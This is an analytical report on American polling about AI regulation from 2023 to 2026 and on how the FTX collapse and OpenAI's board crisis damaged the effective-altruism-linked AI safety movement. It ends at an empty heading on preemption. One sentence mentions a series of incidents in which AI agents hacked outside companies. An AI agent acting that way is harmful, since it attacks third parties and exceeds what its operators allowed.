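# Public support for AI regulation and the damaged reputation of the AI safety movement

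## The movement, its critics and the question

Artificial intelligence became a subject of everyday American politics after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023, majorities of US adults have told pollsters that they want government to regulate AI. The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, charities, funders and campaigners who want rules against severe harm from advanced AI. Its members had argued longest for such rules, but they gained little from this public support. Over the same years, they lost standing with many of the politicians and technology executives whose cooperation they needed.

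Public opinion hardly moved in that time. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited. According to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share was 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the changes since 2023 may be noise. Pew asked the same question each time, though it measures worry, which is less specific than support for a law.

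The movement appears to have fared much worse. Much of its early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with limited resources. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) recounts that EA grew steadily until 2022, then suffered badly when its most famous donor turned out to be a fraudster. By September 2026, the Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media, which Scribner (2026) describes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* as part of a wider campaign by the administration. White House officials had also advised against a meeting between President Trump and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes one of them calling Amodei "a little too weird" for the president.

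So the public stayed worried about AI, even as the safety movement's best-known advocates fell out of favour. Whether this stopped any laws they wanted from passing is a separate and harder question.

### What the advocates wanted, and who paid

The groups in the AI safety movement disagree about much, but most of their requests to government are for rules on testing, reporting, licensing and liability. Testing rules require a developer to check a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Reporting rules require the company to tell the government when it is training a very large model, what its tests found and when something has gone wrong. Both let the company decide whether to release the model. Licensing is the most contested of the four because it lets a regulator refuse permission. Liability rules let people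 sue for harm they have suffered, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to be careful beforehand.

People outside the movement also supported such measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. But the people pressing hardest for these measures often had some connection with EA, a charity movement that on the face of it has little to do with computer science.

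EA dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking how much good each dollar does. Malaria prevention and farm animal welfare scored well by this measure. Some effective altruists, called longtermists, then extended the calculation to people not yet born. If future generations count, and if advanced AI could wipe them out or leave them under the control of machines, then even a small reduction in that risk is worth a great deal of money. Many critics reject at least one of these premises, but for those who accept both, AI safety is one of the best causes to fund.

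According to Scribner, the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many EA adherents also took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety teams. Anthropic's early staff and backers had particularly close ties to EA, though Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, decline the label. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA figure who once ran a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

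The movement also made an early and clumsy attempt at electoral politics. In 2022 a political committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a congressional primary in Oregon that he lost. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) records that one constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds".

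A network with common donors and overlapping staff is easy to describe as a conspiracy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) goes further, alleging a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. The shared funding is real and a fair subject for scrutiny, but it does not by itself show that a campaign created the public's worry, which Pew had already recorded at 52% in the summer of 2023.

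### The two events behind the damage

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, the third-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, with more than a million users. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, held a large part of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay because its accounts were about $8 billion short, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A year later a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

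The affair had nothing to do with AI, but it affected the AI safety movement because Bankman-Fried was the public face of EA. Some people thought his talk of doing good was a cover story, which would make EA one of his victims. Harsher critics thought that a philosophy of maximising good outcomes had made it easier to excuse theft. This second view is much more damaging to anyone who reasons in the same way about AI. Politicians and donors could decide it was prudent to keep their distance without settling which view was right.

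The other event took place inside the AI industry, at OpenAI. A non-profit board controlled the company so that investors could not. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave almost no detail. About 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. On 22 November Altman was back in charge, with a largely new board.

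Two of the directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA. Fortune (2023) pointed this out three days after the dismissal, in an article that set Altman and Bankman-Fried side by side and named the EA crowd among the loudest advocates of guardrails on AI. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only fifteen days before the board dismissed Altman, so it was easy to say that the same philosophy had now nearly wrecked a second company.

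Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misdescribed the company's safety processes, and that two executives had reported psychological abuse. These are complaints about honesty and oversight that directors with no interest in EA could have made. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, played a leading part in Altman's removal before changing sides. An outside law firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But the board had said so little in the first days that the EA explanation went mostly unchallenged.

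Both events belong to a longer sequence:

- **November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy.
- **2 November 2023:** A jury convicts Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud.
- **17–22 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and then reinstates him.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
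- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order aimed at preemption, meaning a federal bar on states' own AI rules.
- **September 2026:** Administration officials attack effective altruism by name.
- **3 November 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.

### Three attitudes that are easy to confuse

Wanting AI regulated, trusting the AI safety movement, and approving of EA are separate attitudes. Knowing whether someone holds one tells you less about whether they hold the others than you would expect from the public debate.

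Some of the movement's sharpest critics want more regulation. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, thinks the safety people are too strange for the job and compares AI with drones. The United States regulated drones through a long, dull, bureaucratic process run by aviation experts. Greenwood asks the reader to imagine that it had instead paid young enthusiasts to think about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. The joke mocks the choice of experts and makes the dull process look rather good. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks that EA has grown too close to the AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to machines, to lead the opposition to those companies.

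Hostility to EA does not follow party lines either. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacks it from the left, as a justification that Silicon Valley's rich adopted for their own power. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. Curi and Caputo's article also describes concern about AI safety as bipartisan by September 2026. At about that time, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were calling for slower development, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

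Approval of EA may have little to do with AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP it would be false to say that "EA is AI safety", and that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Singer (2026) cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. Singer helped to launch the movement, and people who know its tenets are not representative of the country. Even if the figure is accurate, it could reflect approval of EA's global health work, such as providing malaria nets.

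Both opponents and advocates of AI regulation have a reason to conflate support for regulation with support for the AI safety movement. If rules for AI are simply "what EA wants", a voter or senator who dislikes EA can dismiss the rules without examining them. Forlini interprets the administration's attacks as an attempt to discredit a broad anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. EA makes a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, about 69% were male, and the average age was 32. Advocates are tempted to make the reverse mistake and treat the large majority for regulation as evidence that the public trusts them.

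### From opinion to law

Two claims about this period deserve testing. The first is that the reputational damage, meaning a loss of trust that makes others less willing to hear, hire, fund or be seen with someone, worked only through elites. Elites here are elected officials and their staff, technology executives and investors, major donors and national journalists. The second is that public support for AI rules was broad but shallow, and so gave its advocates little political leverage, meaning the power to reward or punish officials for their choices. Both claims concern a process that runs from public opinion, through awareness of the scandals, elite reaction, salience and organisation, to law, and that can fail at any step.

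The public majority for AI regulation is solid if the same pollster, asking the same question, keeps finding it before and after the scandals, and if it holds up in trade-off questions, which name a downside of the policy such as slower development. If the majority disappears once a downside is mentioned, there was little support for the later links in the chain to carry.

Scandals can change a voter's mind directly only if the voter has heard of them, so awareness is the crucial test of the elites-only claim. Rethink Priorities asked 4,890 US adults about EA between July and September 2024, but survey respondents tend to claim knowledge they do not have. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, on the movement's own online forum, partly addresses this problem by comparing awareness of EA with awareness of other terms measured in the same way. Low awareness would support the elites-only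 claim, while high awareness would count heavily against it if those who knew about the scandals also showed weaker support for rules.

For elites, the best evidence is a particular decision, such as a refused meeting, a withdrawn grant, or a vote that an official explains by citing EA. The advice against a meeting with Amodei is one example, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic had fallen out with the administration over other things, and the administration had its own reasons to oppose regulation, above all the race with China. A decision shows damage from FTX only if the official was otherwise open to the rules and backed away because of their advocates' associations. Conversely, a legislator who despises EA but still sponsors a safety bill is evidence that EA's reputation did not determine support for regulation in that case.

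Elites can also pass their distaste on to voters, who often take their opinions from politicians they trust. Political scientists call such a signal an elite cue. If Trump's supporters turned against AI rules after September 2026, the damage would have reached the public through elites. Early signs point the other way. Forlini observes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the attacks began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll cannot establish a trend without an earlier poll that used the same wording, but this one does not support the theory that the attacks worked.

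Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when voting. People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, but officials have to think about voters who name AI unprompted as a top concern or abandon a candidate over it. If hardly anyone does either, an official can vote against the majority and keep their seat.

Organisation can make up for some of this, since a few thousand members who phone their senator may count for more than millions who mildly agree. Money can too, including money spent through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The test of both is whether officials changed position after the pressure arrived, and a large budget alone does not prove that they did, as Flynn's $11 million showed.

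The last link in the chain is law, and the text of a statute can't show whether public opinion influenced it. A bill may pass because companies wanted one national rule, or fail because a governor feared for the state's economy, regardless of what the public thought. Public opinion affected the outcome if pressure from voters or organised groups made officials go against the way they were leaning, but not if officials ignored a steady majority without political consequences.

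## What repeated polls show, 2023 to 2026

In November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, a Harris poll for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found that 82% of US adults favoured government regulation of AI. Two months later, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The first question was about regulation in general and the second was about one particular kind of agency, so the 27-point gap is no evidence that support for regulation fell after the FTX scandal.

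Only a pollster that repeats a question in identical words can show whether support held up. Most AI polls are one-offs, but a few pollsters have repeated their questions. Their results are clear enough to show that opinion on AI regulation has changed, contrary to the common impression.

### Why polls by different firms do not make a trend

Poll results differ from the public's actual views partly by chance, since a different thousand people would have given slightly different answers. They also differ because of bias, which comes from how a firm recruits people, weights their answers, and words the question. A bigger sample reduces the chance error but not the bias. If a firm changes nothing between two polls, its bias should be about the same in both and cancel out when you subtract one result from the other. But the difference between two firms' results also includes the difference between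 their biases, which can easily be larger than any real change in opinion.

In 2023, one survey found that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast. Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023) covered another poll from that year, in which 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. These figures are compatible, because someone who finds the present pace tolerable may still choose "slow down" if the main alternative is "speed up". An advocacy group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, sponsored the second poll, which sampled only registered voters (1,001 of them, according to IAPP's *Poll* (2023)).

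The same problem affects more recent figures. Fox News, polling registered voters ahead of the 2026 midterms, found that 6 in 10 thought the use of AI was moving too fast. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a poll for The Economist in which 71% of Americans said the same about its development. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, gives 64% from an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. These three figures could suggest a sharp rise or a fall depending on their order, so together they support only the claim that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

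Sticking to one firm does not solve the problem if the question changes. YouGov, which interviews people online, carried out three polls in 2023 that touched on AI regulation:

- In February, 58% wanted the AI industry to face more regulation.
- In May, 72% wanted the government to regulate AI heavily or somewhat, according to TechNewsLit (2023).
- In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll that summer, 56% supported federal regulation.

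The May question had no option to leave the rules as they are, so people content with the existing rules could well have chosen "somewhat". That alone might explain much of the gap between the February and May results.

Despite its title, YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) opened with a question about regulating "the technology industry". That question produced a figure of 58%, the same as the February 2023 poll on AI. Charting the two figures together would wrongly suggest that support for AI regulation was flat from 2023 to 2024, when YouGov's actual repeat of the AI question shows a steep rise.

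### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers the longest series of polls, which began in 2021. That year, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was almost the same in 2022, rose by 14 points in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Most of the jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 came from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10% over the same period, and by 2026 it was 9%, half its 2021 level.

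Concern about AI rose sharply after the collapse of FTX, the AI safety movement's best-known donor. Pew Research Center took its 2022 reading in December, about a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy and within weeks of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT and the publicity around it are the most likely reason for the rise, though a series of polls like this cannot identify a cause. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, between the next two readings, which differ by a single point. Concern might have risen even further without the scandals, but the polls show no reversal to attribute to them.

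Concern about AI is also different from support for regulating it. A person can worry about AI and think the government would only make matters worse, and an enthusiast may want AI tested as thoroughly as a new aircraft.

The question also does not record how concerned people are, which helps to explain why its results have been so flat. A person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times. Answers to questions about particular harms have changed much more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In the same poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew Research Center's figure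 rose by only two points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. These results are consistent with each other if many people who were already concerned became more concerned.

### Support for more regulation

YouGov has two series on regulation itself. In the older one, it asks people whether each industry on a list should be regulated much more, somewhat more, somewhat less, much less, or with no change. In the first poll, on 3–10 February 2023, 33% wanted much more regulation of AI and 25% wanted somewhat more, a total of 58% (YouGov, *Regulation of Industries*, 2023). YouGov noted in its article on the results that AI was already near the top of the list, alongside pharmaceuticals and social media.

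YouGov asked the question again on 9–12 September 2024. In *Regulation of Industries* (YouGov, 2024), 49% wanted much more regulation of AI and 23% wanted somewhat more, a total of 72%. YouGov (2024) calculated the increase as 15 points (the rounded figures give 14) and found that AI had overtaken pharmaceuticals as the industry that the most people wanted to see more regulated.

The other industries on the list serve as a rough control. If Americans had become keener on regulation in general, or if YouGov's panel had changed in some way, support should have risen for all of them. For most it hardly moved between the two polls, so people had changed their minds about AI in particular. The total for pharmaceuticals went from 64% to 66%, and the total for firearms from 55% to 57%.

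Support for regulating AI seems to have kept rising. In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), from 17–20 March 2026, 79% wanted more regulation of AI, with 59% wanting much more and 20% somewhat more. The total was still 65% for pharmaceuticals and 57% for firearms. Support for regulating social media had also risen, by 9 points since 2024, but AI remained well ahead of every other industry, none of which had more than 44% calling for much more regulation.

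Between February 2023 and March 2026, the share of Americans who were unsure whether the AI industry needed more regulation fell from 16% to 8%. The share who wanted no change also fell from 16% to 8%, and the share who wanted less regulation fell from 10% to 5%. Most Americans who made up their minds during this period seem to have favored more regulation.

In the newer series, YouGov asks about AI on its own ("Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?") and offers much the same answers. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 41% said AI should be much more regulated and 30% said somewhat more on 5–7 March 2025, a total of 71%. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the figures for 31 March to 2 April 2026 were 48% and 27%, a total of 75%.

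The two series should not be combined, because respondents judged AI in different contexts. In mid-March 2026, 59% wanted the AI industry to be "much more regulated". Two weeks later, in the other series, only 48% wanted the same for AI. Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks. In the first poll, respondents judged AI alongside industries such as dairy and railroads, which may have made it look like an obvious candidate for regulation. In the second, they judged AI alone and also answered questions about how they felt about it and how far they trusted it.

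### How much of the change could be chance

The newer series appears to show total support rising by 4 points and support for "much more" regulation rising by 7. Whether these increases are real depends on the margin of error, which YouGov gives as 4 points for the 2025 poll and 3.8 for the 2026 poll. This means, roughly, that if YouGov repeated a poll many times in the same week, about 19 in 20 results would fall within that distance of the true figure.

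Both polls contain chance error, so the margin on the difference between them is larger than the margin on either one. It is less than the sum of the two, because the polls are unlikely to miss by the full amount in opposite directions. The margins combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. With 4 points on each poll, the calculation is:

√(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points

This is an upper limit, because a poll's stated margin applies to a result of 50% and shrinks as results move towards 0% or 100%. For totals between 70% and 80%, the margin on the difference is closer to 5 points.

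The 4-point rise in total support is within the margin of error. It may be real, but two samples could easily differ by that much even if public opinion hadn't changed. The 7-point rise in "much more" responses is just outside the margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

There are still reasons for caution. The margin of error assumes something close to a random sample, but YouGov surveys people who have volunteered to take polls and weights them to resemble the country. Each poll also contains dozens of results, and about one in twenty will exceed the margin by chance alone. The regulation question kept the same wording, but the 2026 questionnaire lists two new questions before it, about how much AI will affect society and people's own lives. Thinking about this first might have made some respondents slightly more supportive of strong rules.

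Chance is a less plausible explanation for the rise in the industry series, where support for much more regulation went from 49% in September 2024 to 59% in March 2026. In the March 2026 poll, YouGov asked only 683 of its 1,116 respondents about AI, which widens the margin of error to about 5 points. The 2024 result, from 1,124 people, has a margin of just under 4 points, and the margin on the difference is about 6.4. The 10-point rise is well outside that margin, while the 7-point rise in total support, from 72% to 79%, is only just outside it.

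Two separate samples, asked differently worded questions, both suggest that people have come to hold their views more strongly. Other YouGov results fit this. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society was 41% in March 2024, 40% in March 2025 and 46% in spring 2026. All of the increase was in "very negative" answers, which rose from 17% in both earlier polls to 24%. Concern that AI might end the human race rose from 37% to 45% in the last year of that period. YouGov (2025) had already reported increases on both questions later in 2025, so the shift did not happen all at once.

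Not every worry grew. The share of respondents who were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs was 48% in March 2025 and 45% a year later. Concern about AI helping criminals was also flat. This is mildly reassuring about the method, since a panel that had become gloomier overall would probably have shown more concern about everything.

### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little" in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July. About 8% said "too much" both times. Before rounding, the rise in "too little" is 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. Because the interval includes zero, these results do not establish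 that support grew.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also checked this by comparing each person's answers for the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, which removes some of the noise that comes from interviewing different people. The average change was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. That is closer to a clear rise but still includes zero. Between the same two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than the margin of error. The surveys were therefore sensitive enough to detect a large shift in opinion on regulation over those four months, had there been one.

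All these questions are about regulation in general. The University of Maryland has also polled people twice on a specific rule, closer to what the AI safety movement has asked for, that would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions. In 2024, 72% were in favour, and in a later survey 74% were. Respondents also considered arguments on both sides, and a majority found it convincing that the rule would be government over-reach. Their support is therefore harder to dismiss as an unthinking preference for more rules. However, there are only two surveys, and the difference between their results is trivial.

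Public support for regulating AI has coexisted with doubt that the government can do it well. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and described this view as largely consistent since 2023.

The pattern also appears in Britain, where 72% of people said in 2025 that they would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023, according to UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* (2025).

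The table brings together the main American series. Each row can be read across, but differences between rows may only reflect the wording.

| Pollster and question | Readings | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | US adults |
| YouGov: the AI industry should be more regulated | 58% (Feb 2023), 72% (Sept 2024), 79% (March 2026) | 874; 1,124; 683 |
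| The same question, "much more" only | 33%, 49%, 59% | as above |
| YouGov: AI should be more regulated | 71% (March 2025), 75% (March–April 2026) | 1,132; 1,099 |
| The same question, "much more" only | 41%, 48% | as above |
| YouGov: AI will have negative effects on society | 41% (March 2024), 40% (March 2025), 46% (March–April 2026) | 1,043; 1,132; 1,099 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) | 1,330; 1,320 |
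| Quinnipiac University: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) | US adults |

The table omits some of the most quoted polls because a single poll cannot show a trend. One is a 2024 Pew survey. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 58% of respondents thought the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI, while 21% thought it had "gone too far". Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* instead describes the finding as greater concern about too little regulation than about too much. Worrying that the government might do too little is different from judging that it has done too little, so a later poll could match one description but not the other.

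AP-NORC's 64% for "too fast" also comes from a single poll, as do the results Reuters/Ipsos gathered the same week in October 2026. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises the Reuters/Ipsos poll as finding that most voters want the government to write new AI regulations and think neither the administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough.

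### What "steady" can mean

Support was steady in the sense that a majority wanted more regulation whenever a pollster repeated the question. The lowest reading in either YouGov series was 58%, in February 2023, before most Americans had formed much of an opinion about AI. The share wanting less regulation never rose above 10%.

If the description means that the majority stayed the same size, it is wrong for the only regulation series that goes back to 2023. Total support in that series grew by 21 points in three years, about two-thirds of it before the autumn of 2024. The impression of a plateau comes largely from answers to Pew's question about concern, which levelled off in 2023. A fair summary is that the majority was secure from 2023 to 2025 and grew early in that period, and that in 2026 more of its members wanted much stronger rules.

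This growth coincided with the worst of the AI safety movement's troubles. Bankman-Fried's conviction and Altman's dismissal both happened between YouGov's polls of February 2023 and September 2024. If the public had turned against AI regulation because of its advocates, support would have fallen or at least stopped growing. It is harder to rule out that the scandals slowed the growth, because polls cannot measure how much support would have grown without them.

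The table cannot show whether the administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 changed public opinion, because every series ends before the campaign began. The AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos polls came afterwards and found majorities worried about the pace of AI and in favour of new rules, but there are no earlier answers to the same questions to compare them with. The best test would be for YouGov or the Annenberg Public Policy Center to ask its regulation question again.

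The questions in the table that produced these majorities also mention no drawbacks of regulation, such as slower AI development. Gallup has included such a drawback in its own polling.

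## How question wording changes the size of the majority

In 2025 Gallup asked US adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

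So a majority can still favor regulation when a poll mentions a drawback. But the drawback in Gallup's question was vague, since few people would notice in their own lives that AI was developing "more slowly". The alternative was also extreme, so someone who wanted slightly lighter rules and slightly faster progress had no suitable answer. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. Most respondents also wanted the United States to lead, with 79% saying it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others.

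Other pollsters have asked about a more serious drawback of regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that the 1,741 registered voters surveyed still chose rules when they were warned that America might lose its lead in AI. Just before the midterms, Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026) reported a similar preference for safety measures over winning the AI race.

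Leaving out the cost is only one way to inflate a majority. Some people agree with whatever a pollster reads to them, and others invent an opinion on the spot. The organisation paying for the poll also decides what to ask and what to publish.

### Agreeing with the statement

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, out of politeness or to finish the survey sooner. It inflates support for whichever position the statement expresses. Asking the same people about the same subject in a different format can reveal it.

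In May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Echelon Insights asked voters about the proposal in two ways. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, commissioned the poll. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, while 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The loaded phrasing probably accounts for some of the 22-point difference and agreement bias for the rest.

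The technology industry has used the same format. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult carried out for the trade association, asked voters whether they agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities "and should not set national security standards" for AI. Of those asked, 68% agreed. The question combines two claims, and the second is hard to dispute because few people think a city council should set national security standards. TechNet's summary of the results dropped the word "national", which made the answers look like opposition to state regulation.

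The AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 poll on slowing AI down, has also benefited from agreement bias. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% to 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under human control, including one calling for a guaranteed "off switch". When the institute instead described a policy and gave an argument for and against it, support ranged from 55% to 71%. The policies differed from the statements, so agreement bias can't explain the whole gap. But the 86% who agreed with an off switch deserve less weight than the 71% who backed mandatory safety tests after reading that such tests might slow innovation.

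### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have never thought about how government should regulate AI, but will still answer a question about it. One sign of this is how many choose "not sure" when it is offered. In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov found that 11% of respondents were unsure whether AI needed more or less regulation, while 30% were unsure about a more specific question, whether the federal government should block state AI laws. Pollsters who leave out "not sure" push these people to pick a side.

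Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that support for regulation rose with education and with knowledge of AI. This is evidence against the idea that uninformed answers inflate the majority, since support should then be weaker among people who know more about AI.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland took a more direct approach in July and August 2025, informing 1,202 adults before asking for their views. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took about 20 minutes. The first proposal was for government tests of AI that makes important decisions about people. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, alternating, and rated how convincing each was. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10 and finally said whether they favoured it. Experts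 from both sides had reviewed the arguments.

Respondents took the objections seriously. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against these tests convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for the arguments in favour. Large majorities nonetheless supported every proposal:

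| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI can make important decisions about people | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
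| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |

A sixth proposal, for a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision, had 74% support, with almost no difference between the parties. Republicans supported all the domestic proposals slightly more than Democrats did, which is unusual for business regulation. Independents were the least supportive. They were also the least likely to have heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI (53%, compared with 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats).

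These results are good evidence that people still support testing after hearing the other side, but they probably overstate how strong that support is. The survey had no "not sure" option. On the 0-to-10 scale, 70% rated government tests above the midpoint, which was labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9 points of the 79% came from people who found the idea tolerable at best. Agreement bias may also have affected the answers. The first argument for testing was convincing to 83% of respondents and the first argument against it to 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and they spent 20 minutes on balanced reading. Most voters will never give the subject that much attention, so the results may not reflect the opinions politicians have to deal with.

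### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating politicians and the public about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks. The institute has a sister organisation that lobbies for such policies. TechNet represents technology companies. Both the institute and TechNet have an interest in the answers, and both publish full questionnaires, so readers can see where that interest affected the wording of the questions.

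The sponsor's influence is clearest in which result it emphasizes. In June 2025 TechNet had Morning Consult ask voters whether they preferred one national AI policy or 50 state ones, and 71% chose the national policy. Respondents then answered a series of questions, most of which contained arguments against state laws, before answering the original question again. According to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 76% now preferred the national policy. Moore (2025), TechNet's president, cited the 76% in an article urging Congress to take the lead, without mentioning the 71% or the questions asked in between.

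Campaigners for regulation are also selective about which polls they cite and where they conduct their own. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), lists dozens of polls by various firms, but its section on preemption cites two polls that found opposition to it and neither of TechNet's. In May 2026 Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies, surveyed likely voters in California's 23rd district and Massachusetts's 3rd, the home districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, whose preemption bill the group was fighting.

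A poll finding is more credible if sponsors with opposite interests both reach it, or if a pollster with no stake in the outcome does. A sponsor's interest in the result doesn't by itself make the numbers false.

### Six questions about preemption

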